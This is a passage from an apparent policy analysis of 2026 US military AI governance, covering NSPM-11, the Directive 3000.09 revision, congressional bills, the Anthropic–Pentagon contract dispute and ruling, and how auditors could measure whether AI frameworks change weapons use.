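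The memo's public text doesn't mention human judgment or Directive 3000.09, though a classified annex might. The directive still applied after the memo was issued. Under the memo, the department will measure how fast programmes deploy AI, how quickly operations run, how much people use the systems and what impact they have on the mission. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. An officer who sends back a doubtful target list slows the operation. The memo doesn't define "mission impact", and unless someone counts wrong targets under it, the officer's caution will be recorded only as a delay.

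Hegseth also wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. That is enough time to test a model, and probably enough to see how officers handle a few hundred planted errors. But a unit would have to repeat the exercise with each new version.

### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

On 5 June, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

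There is a good case for annual reviews. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology will be out of date six months later, and the directive does not cover targeting software. But annual reviews also give each administration a chance every year to loosen the rules, and a weapon that takes five years to develop could be subject to several versions of them.

NSPM-11 says little about what the update should contain. The update must promote AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The phrase "appropriate human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that competitors use AI with little regard for it. Commanders remain accountable "at every level of command" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance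 and civil liberties, but these obligations don't include the choice of targets.

Other parts of NSPM-11 could help an operator, so it isn't simply deregulation. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This resembles the power to act in the AutoPractices definition of human agency, although NSPM-11 doesn't specify who should have that power. It also gives officials 120 days to draw up standard testing methods and a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations.

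The new directive was due on 3 September. By early December there were no public reports of a revised version, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a text without releasing it. The 2023 directive is the latest publicly known version, and the revision's effect on human judgment, testing and senior review is unknown.

When a new text appears, a reader could start with the clause requiring designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", then check whether reviewers must still see a demonstration before a system is fielded and whether the list of exemptions has grown. The reader could also check whether the text requires a human to always be in the loop, as the Pentagon claims is the case. Such a requirement would make the new text stricter than its predecessor, at least if the rule specified which decisions it covered.

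### Questions and bills in Congress

A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions about the update. Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent friendly fire, including from "targeting recommendations" by decision-support systems, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He asked whether adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident that would lead a host country to expel American forces, and whether the Pentagon had assessed this. His other questions were about balancing speed against the risk of such manipulation, briefing allies, and which staff work on civilian harm.

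Most of these questions concern the safety of American troops and bases, which makes them shrewd ones to put to a department in a hurry. None is directly about who will make each decision under the new rules, although Gallego does raise the concern in his letter that a revision might curtail human judgment. He wanted answers by 26 June. He had received none when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter, but the deadline hadn't passed.

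The Senate Armed Services Committee was meanwhile trying to put parts of the directive into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Arms Control Today, the draft spells out some of what this involves:

- operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation;
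- a fail-safe must allow manual control;
- the system must give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The draft would also write the existing review process into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that it would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks unless the planning includes appropriate human judgment. That provision could cover the officer with the target list, whom the directive does not cover.

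The committee repeats the directive's word "appropriate", so the central clause would be as hard to violate in law as it is in the directive. The surrounding requirements are firmer because an inspector can check whether a weapon has an off switch and logs its reasons. Those logs would also give an investigator much of the information needed for the decision map. But the draft, as these reports describe it, sets no minimum time for deliberation.

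The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. But it is bolder in that it would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". The revision would close the gap in coverage, but the next secretary could revise the directive again.

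In the summer Arms Control Today described the Senate framework's path to final passage as uncertain.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced on 30 September that he wanted an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would set up a component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The aim is to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer.

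Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which matters for oversight. The 2023 directive leaves design and training to the services and use to the combatant commanders. If one headquarters could both develop weapons and direct their use, the officer who wanted a drone fielded quickly might also certify that its operators were ready. The Senate's version of such a command would keep some of the separation, since its weapons would enter combat through other commands.

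A single commander could also make it clearer who is responsible. Today an investigator might have to trace a faulty drone through several offices, each with its own doctrine and training. Whether the new command improves this will depend on who reviews its weapons.

The plans published so far focus on speed. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns the senior review or testing. The two officials in charge report directly to Hegseth. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the two wrote that if legislation is "not forthcoming", the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

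The Senate bill contains a similar command. If the 30 November memo still included plans in case Congress did not act, the bill had presumably not become law in its June form by then, and its human-judgment clause was probably still only a proposal.

### Anthropic's two limits

While officials and legislators argued over public rules, Anthropic was trying to limit the use of its software by contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using its Claude model since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened, mostly from facts neither side disputes.

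Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed more than its commercial policy, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

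Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This objection rested largely on the state of the technology, so better models could remove it. The company also believed that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

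The Pentagon replied that such choices belong to the chain of command. Officers answer to civilian leaders appointed by an elected president, while a software company is not accountable to voters in this way. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

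Michael's account is the strongest part of the government's case, but the District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei had also said publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Manufacturers often state what their products can't safely do, and an air force doesn't give up its authority by respecting an engine's temperature limit. Amodei's point about reliability was a limit of that kind. But Anthropic also said that giving up its restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values", which sounds more like a veto. If one supplier's values can restrict the armed forces, another supplier could impose values that the public might like much less.

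In practice the veto would have been weak. The court called the policy a "purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model in use, so it would have had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

The limits also did not cover the most common case. As the court describes them, they did not stop Claude from helping to prepare a target list for an officer to approve. A strike on an out-of-date target after a hurried approval would have violated neither limit.

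### The designation and the ruling

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, the day before the war with Iran began.

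The law behind the designation lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems when an adversary might sabotage them. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under that law and skipped steps it requires.

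The government's conduct had undermined its argument. It had treated Anthropic as both essential enough to compel and too dangerous to use, and those positions are hard to reconcile. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on the contract. By the time of the ruling, the government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation.

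Lin did not decide who should set the human role in war. Under her order, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier by lawful means. A company can therefore publish its limits and argue for them without this kind of punishment, but it can still lose the contract, and its limits would then no longer apply to the Pentagon.

The ruling did not end the dispute. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal, and that Anthropic was fighting a separate designation, under a different statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. Neither matter was settled at the end of August. After the March injunction, the Pentagon's chief technology officer had said that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Relations were warmer elsewhere in government.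 The court cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in the spring.

NSPM-11 has since made such limits harder to maintain. It directs agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. One of these policies is that no company should be able to prevent the use of a system that the armed forces depend on. Anthropic's limits gave it no technical power to prevent use, so it is debatable whether a similar clause would violate the policy, but a cautious supplier would probably leave it out.

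### What other suppliers accept

A supplier's public usage policy is a poor guide to its military terms, since Anthropic had different rules for the Pentagon and for ordinary customers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just gained from his company's loss. The court's order does not reproduce OpenAI's terms, so readers cannot use it to check whether he was right.

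Anthropic's terms would have ruled out using Claude to select targets for a loitering munition that searches an area for tanks of a certain model and attacks without further approval. The standard "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth ordered for all suppliers allows this as long as the law does, and no American statute or treaty in force requires a person to approve each attack.

Under that clause, the supplier's terms add no limits of their own. The Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons do limit how the software is used, but Hegseth can change them without asking the supplier. If the revised directive drops the senior review, the software's permitted uses will widen that same day, without any change to the contract.

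### The argument that delay costs lives

The government defends all this mainly by arguing that delay leads to deaths. Trump wrote that Anthropic's position put "AMERICAN LIVES at risk", and NSPM-11 claims that AI can protect troops and help minimise harm to civilians. The argument should be taken seriously because, if soldiers are dying in drone attacks and a new defence would save some of them, every extra month of testing means more deaths, even though no inquiry will identify the soldiers it would have saved.

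Suppose that a new defence against drones would save 10 soldiers a month, and that testers want three more months, during which 30 soldiers would die without it. The software may also have a flaw that would lead it to shoot down an airliner carrying 200 people, and the tests would reveal it. If the chance of such a flaw is 10%, fielding the system untested would cause 20 deaths on average, and the government is right to hurry. If the chance is 20%, the average rises to 40 deaths, and it is better to wait for the tests. The break-even point is 15%.

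These numbers are invented, but real decisions have the same structure, and the answer varies from system to system. Hegseth gave one answer for all systems when he said that the risks of delay outweigh those of imperfect alignment, before anyone had estimated either risk. The 2023 directive had already accommodated the government's argument through its exemptions and waiver. A commander can also field a system in a restricted mode, with an operator approving each shot, while testing continues.

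The argument also applies to some safeguards much more than others. Realistic tests can take months, but writing down who sets the alert threshold takes an afternoon, and software can log what an officer saw without slowing the officer. Checking the age of a database entry takes minutes and might have spared the school in Minab.

Troops also die when forces field weapons too early or without enough training, as in the Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003. Gallego's first question was about friendly fire.

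### Who can change each kind of rule

American officials needed much more agreement to change some of these rules than others. The treaty row is hypothetical because states have not yet drafted a treaty on autonomous weapons.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it | Who can waive or escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020 | The defense secretary, by memo | Any official who reads it loosely |
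| Directive | 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leaders, or the president by ordering them to | The deputy secretary, for the senior review; perhaps the Barrier Removal Board, for more |
| Contract | Anthropic's two limits | Both parties together | The buyer, by changing supplier or by breaking the terms unseen |
| Statute | Senate clause on human judgment, if enacted | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber without the president | Only people whom the law itself empowers |
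| Treaty | Possible protocol on autonomous weapons | The states that join it | A state that withdraws, after the notice period |

Of the differences on the list, the one between a directive and a statute is the largest. One sentence in NSPM-11 ordered the rewriting of Directive 3000.09, and another rescinded NSPM-11's predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, along with "associated guidance". The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in statute, so it could not have waived the senior review if Congress had put it into law before January.

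A treaty can be harder still to leave in wartime. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires a year's notice of withdrawal, and a state that is fighting when the year ends remains bound until the conflict is over. A protocol under the convention would therefore still bind a government that had joined it when that government most wanted to leave. The United States, which declined even the voluntary summit text of 2026, might well stay out.

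Making rules hard to change also makes them hard to improve. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the directive's drafters had designed it to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about an update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law that humans have the central role in decisions about force. Dividing the rules between a statute and the directive seems sensible. The statute could require a named person for each decision, a record and an outside check, while the directive could set review times and test methods that officials could revise as the software changed.

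A lasting rule doesn't help if nobody can enforce it. Anthropic won because it had lost business, could afford lawyers and could point to specific steps that Hegseth had skipped, and a final ruling still took six months. An officer who had too little time to judge a target, or a family whose house the resulting strike destroyed, would find it much harder to bring a case about "appropriate levels of human judgment". By its own terms, NSPM-11 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

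Officials can also weaken a rule by cutting the staff who apply it. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for showing that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. In its budget request the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

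## Measuring whether a framework has changed how systems are used

Measuring a framework's effect would require comparing what an armed force did with what it would have done without the framework. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so governments and researchers tend to cite more visible signs, such as signatures, new offices and training courses.

### What would count as an effect

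The possible evidence falls into four levels, from weak to strong.

1. A government adopts a text, which shows that it wants to be associated with the principles.
2. It sets up offices and procedures, such as a review board or a compulsory course. These cost money and make it someone's job to apply the text.
3. Officials alter, delay or refuse a system because of the text.
4. Operators make better decisions or fewer people come to harm, and someone has measured the change.

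An army could sign every declaration, appoint a responsible AI officer in each department and still field exactly the weapon it had planned.

Outsiders rarely learn when officials have altered or refused a system. Many programmes are classified, and companies have no reason to publicise a weapon that reviewers rejected. An engineer may also add an approval button at the first design meeting to avoid a review. The rule has then affected the design, but there is no refusal to count and perhaps no record of why the button was added.

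Even when people are more involved than the technology requires, the rule may not be the reason. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones and the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. Earlier versions of the Switchblade could pursue a chosen target after losing their communications link, but operators still mostly piloted them until the final dive. Directive 3000.09 could explain this, but autonomous weapons can also be hacked or react unexpectedly to their surroundings, so a sensible commander might keep an operator involved without any directive.

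Changes in behaviour or harm are even harder to attribute to a framework. Militaries often introduce a new framework alongside new software or training, or during a new war. If the framework requires people to report mistakes, the number of recorded mistakes may rise while the actual number falls.

Detecting a change in the rate of wrong strikes also requires a very large sample. If a framework cut the rate from 5% to 4%, a researcher would need about 6,700 strikes under the old rules and as many under the new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 13,400, is slightly more than the number of targets US forces struck in the air war against Iran, and someone would have to assess each strike reliably. Tests with planted errors are much more practical. If training raised the share of errors that officers catch from 30% to 45%, about 160 planted errors in each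 group would be enough, or somewhat more if a few officers supplied most of the answers.

### What American auditors have checked

Adoption is well documented. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed the Political Declaration by November 2024. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), secretariat of the Global Commission, notes that the 2026 summit text cites the Commission's report. It calls this a "direct contribution to advancing policy action" (HCSS, 2026), but the citation shows only that one text influenced another.

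The best evidence about offices and procedures comes from two American auditors. One is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains seven recommendations on how the Pentagon manages AI, and the Pentagon accepted all of them. By August 2026, GAO had closed six as implemented.

The Pentagon met most of GAO's recommendations by issuing documents. One recommendation asked for guidance that defined outcomes and included performance indicators. GAO closed it after the Pentagon published a strategy with goals and a process for choosing indicators, without requiring evidence that any indicator had improved. Another called for a plan to bring users onto a shared platform for developing AI. The Pentagon wrote a roadmap and later abandoned the platform for other tools, and GAO counts that recommendation as implemented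 too.

The GAO recommendation still open is the most relevant to who decides what. It calls for guidance defining the roles and responsibilities of the services and other organisations that work together on AI. Pentagon officials now expect to finish the guidance by April 2027, five years after the audit. It will set out how organisations divide work among themselves, but won't address how to divide work between an officer and a computer program.

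The DoD Inspector General reported in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) that the office's founding directive, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff to publish policy. Some told the evaluators that the lack of policy had caused confusion about the office's role.

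The inspector general had also planned to examine how the office bought and developed AI products, which might have revealed a system that the rules had changed. But the evaluators found so much unfinished work on strategy and policy that they covered only those areas and left the products for a possible later evaluation.

Guidance may go unused. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) compares how the American services buy AI. The Air Force has the most structured guidebook, but programme offices adopt it inconsistently because it is informal. Each service's testers also decide for themselves how much evidence a system needs, including sample sizes and which hostile conditions to simulate. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force program that predicts engine faults, its testers would not be required to look at the Air Force's results. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, works mainly from published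 documents, so the paper is better evidence of missing standards than of what testers do in practice.

FEDweek reports that GAO found the Pentagon had not assigned responsibility for defining and identifying its AI workforce, which makes it hard to check whether the right people have been trained. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the federal agencies GAO spoke to did not regularly collect and share lessons from buying AI, and without a record of why a purchase went badly, an agency can't show that its principles improved the next one.

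Two other evaluations come closer to the use of force. In May 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026) published an assessment of how well the department had carried out its plan for reducing civilian harm, though the plan covers far more than AI. A classified joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven is dated 10 February 2026, 18 days before the strike on the school in Minab. In June, the DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) listed it among evaluations with recommendations still open. The public can't tell whether those recommendations concern how people review targets.

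### How often the senior review has happened

The senior review under Directive 3000.09 should be the easiest place to find a refusal, because three named officials must approve a weapon twice. The only clear public figure is zero, from March 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". That statement covers only about the first six years of the policy, which began in November 2012, but people sometimes take it for a 2023 finding because news reports repeated it when the directive was revised that year. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review.

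Officials then became less forthcoming. In January 2023 the Pentagon told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in August a senior official said "We have started that process" and that the new version's rigour was "being put into practice". The official added that the subject was not unclassified, and a spokesperson later declined to say whether any system had been through a review. The August remark suggests that at least one review had begun, but it does not show how that review ended.

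There are several possible reasons why no weapon had been reviewed by 2019. Breaking Defense suggests that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for those that did. Some weapons might also have been exempt, as the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis are when they defend against sudden or massed attack. Others were too early in development to need a review. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover the laboratory and prototype stage, which was then as far as the most advanced autonomous programmes had got.

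The directive may also have discouraged people from proposing such weapons. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that before 2023 it had not been clear whom to ask or how to start a review. If that put off even one programme, the review requirement had a large effect without a review taking place. An unused review process is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the policy restrained anyone.

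Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and others often cite a nonexistent American requirement for a human in the loop. A programme manager who believed in it might have insisted on an approval button. The directive would then have increased human involvement because someone had misread it, and the effect could disappear once they read it properly.

Congress has asked for better figures by requiring the Pentagon to report annually on lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems* reproduces the law, which made the first report due by 31 December 2025. Each report must list the weapons that officials have approved, those for which they have waived review, those under review and those not approved. A weapon listed as not approved would be the clearest evidence yet that the directive had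 stopped one.

The reports go to the defence committees and must be unclassified, though they may have a classified annex. The law doesn't require anyone to publish them. The Congressional Research Service described the duty in March 2026 without citing a figure from any report. The law also doesn't require the Pentagon to explain a refusal or to list weapons that engineers altered to win approval or that a service had classified as exempt. The separate duty to report waivers is more detailed. Under the text in ETO AGORA, each notice must give the reason, describe the system and estimate how long the waiver will last.

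In June 2026, Omar's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* proposed that the annual reports also assess whether the military reviews and uses these weapons in a way that ensures human command responsibility. This would improve the reports by making them cover use as well as approval. But it would require only an assessment, so the Pentagon could comply with a few paragraphs of general assurances and no numbers.

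### What became of the responsible AI staff and toolkit

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit was meant to turn the 2020 principles into practical checks on AI projects. The DoD Inspector General quotes the AI office's description of it as "a voluntary process" that tracks how well a project follows the principles and helps to improve it. It can still change a system, for example if a developer fills in the forms and realises that nobody has tested the software at night. But a developer who expects trouble can skip it, so the projects that use it will probably be the more careful ones anyway, and comparing them with other projects would overstate the toolkit's effect.

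The Chief Digital and AI Office's organisation chart still included a Responsible AI unit on 13 February 2025 (CDAO, 2025). DefenseScoop reports that many of the office's senior leaders and technical staff left that year and that, according to budget documents, its chief technology officer's directorate "no longer exists". In August 2025 the office began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The memo ordering the move presented it as a way to drive adoption.

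It is unclear whether the Responsible AI unit survived these changes or whether projects still use the toolkit. CDAO still describes its systems as "secure and responsible" and people as "the ultimate decision-makers". This wording is at most evidence of adoption, since keeping it on a website costs much less than keeping staff.

### Britain, NATO and the Netherlands

Outside the United States, most of what governments have published about implementation describes offices and procedures. In Britain, the annual statements on ethical assurance under JSP 936 would be strong evidence if they listed projects that officials had changed or stopped. But the instructions also allow statements that record only that staff followed the process, which would not be strong evidence.

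NATO announced in February 2023 that its Data and AI Review Board would write a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a standard affects weapons only if some systems fail it, or if developers fix problems because they expect their systems would otherwise fail.

The Netherlands has mostly worked through the summits. The day before the A Coruña summit, HCSS held a workshop on applying a RACI matrix to military AI. The matrix records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed at each stage, so it is similar to the decision map suggested above for the launcher software. A defence ministry would benefit from filling one in, but the workshop covered how to use the matrix, not a case where a ministry had used one.

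UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a report from regional consultations that includes figures on which kinds of assurance states prioritise when buying military AI. The figures could show what buyers care about, but contracts may not reflect those stated priorities. The institute also launched voluntary guidelines for industry, on which Microsoft and other companies collaborated.

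None of these sources identifies a system that a state altered, delayed or refused because of its responsible AI principles. The best-documented changes, to how Patriot and Maven were used, followed disasters, and those disasters explain the changes better than any framework does.

### Evidence from outside the military

Two older civilian studies tested or examined assumptions that military frameworks also rely on.

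McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a code of ethics changes decisions in software development. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each involving an ethical choice. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, and found no observable effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

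This result is a reason not to expect much from a list of principles that people read once. It is weaker evidence against a rule that requires a named official's signature, because participants faced no consequences for ignoring the code. With 168 people, the researchers could also have missed a small effect. Answers to written scenarios may differ from what developers do at work, where a colleague might bring up the code in an argument with a manager.

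In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Existing research suggested that people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. Green concluded that the policies therefore made it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials could point to the human who was supposed to catch the mistakes.

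The first finding is Green's interpretation of other people's experiments, and it is probably too pessimistic for trained staff, judging by the experiment with West Point cadets. But Green's remedy doesn't depend on people always failing. It would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works and submit it for public approval before using the algorithm. Directive 3000.09 includes the demonstration before fielding but not the public approval.

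Later research found that compliance is also hard to measure when organizations have discretion over whether a rule applies to them. A New York City law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tools fall within it. An armed service has similar discretion when it classifies its own weapon as semi-autonomous, so the number of reviews means little without the number of weapons that were kept out of review.

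### Three explanations of how frameworks act

One explanation is that frameworks work slowly, by shaping contracts, test plans and courses. If so, weapons designed after a rule should differ from those designed before it, even under leaders who dislike the rule. Ordinary paperwork should also show the rule's influence, for example in a contract clause on interfaces. The Air Force guidebook and JSP 936 are early signs of this. But the American directive is 14 years old, long enough for some weapons to go from idea to service, and nobody has published an example of a weapon it changed. Defenders can reasonably reply that successful changes look like normal engineering and never get reported.

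Another explanation is that frameworks legitimise what armed forces already do or want to do. If so, exemptions should fit existing weapons, refusals should be few, and officials should cite the rules mainly to answer critics. Much of the evidence fits. The directive exempts existing US air defences, and the 2023 revision extended the exemption to networked defences supervised remotely. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". However, a clear procedure can both permit weapons and improve them. Legitimation also can't explain why some defence leaders saw the earlier version as an obstacle.

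A third possibility, which Bode and Watts argued in the case of air defence, is that practice sets the norm and the texts follow. If so, armed forces would settle on a human role first and officials would write it down later. When a new text conflicted with established practice, officials would reinterpret the text rather than change the practice. The history of air defence fits this order, since designers automated the operator's job decades before anyone wrote a policy on autonomy.

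Exemptions for existing weapons don't show whether a framework's purpose is legitimation or whether practice sets the norm, because they are consistent with both. A better test is what officials do when a framework requires something that a weapon in service lacks, such as a log of what the operator saw. If frameworks change practice slowly, engineers will eventually add the log. If practice sets the norm, officials will decide that the existing records are good enough. If the framework's purpose is legitimation, officials will announce the requirement prominently but put little money into meeting it.

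The explanations can each be right about different systems. For air defence, the public evidence favours the explanation that practice came before the frameworks. For software that recommends targets, it is too early to expect much gradual influence, because the frameworks are very recent and few of them cover such software. Legitimation is a danger there, because a commander can truthfully say that a human approved every target. For new drones, the decisive evidence is probably in classification decisions and review files that outsiders can't read.

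### What a parliament or auditor could ask for

Any of these figures would be more informative than another statement of principles, but a ministry that wanted to look good could distort each of them.

| Indicator | What it would reveal | How a ministry could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems approved, altered, delayed, refused, waived and classed as exempt, with reasons | Whether the rule ever changes a system | Classify doubtful weapons as exempt, or count trivial alterations | An auditor reclassifies a random sample |
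| Share of planted errors that operators catch, and of correct recommendations they reject | Whether operators can judge the output | Plant obvious errors, warn the operators or pick the best ones | Outsiders write the errors and choose the shifts |
| Spread of review times, with the evidence opened for each target | Whether people have time to judge, and use it | Publish only the average, or leave files open on the screen | The auditor gets the raw logs |
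| Error rate in a random sample of approved targets that a separate team checks again | Whether bad targets get through | Give the team the same out-of-date records | The team collects its own recent evidence |
| Failures and near misses, with the correction made for each | Whether the force learns from mistakes | Discourage reporting so that the count looks low | Compare reports with logs, and don't reward low counts |

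An American version could draw on existing and proposed records. The annual reports to Congress already cover part of the first row, and the incident repository in the Senate's draft defence bill, as described by Arms Control Today, would cover much of the last row. The targeting records required by the draft would help less, because they document which targets the weapon selects but not what the operator decides.

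Staff numbers are a useful supplement because they are easy to obtain. Gallego (2026) asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had "dedicated personnel" analysing civilian harm while it developed, tested and fielded weapons. A ministry could answer yes after merely giving existing staff a new title, so evaluators should also ask what those staff had changed or stopped in the past year.

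Most of the figures would have to stay secret in wartime, but auditors with security clearance could still collect them and publish whether each was getting better or worse. They should start before the next framework takes effect. The Pentagon is due to revise Directive 3000.09, and unless someone measures how many planted errors operators catch under the 2023 version, nobody will be able to tell whether the new version changed how many they catch.
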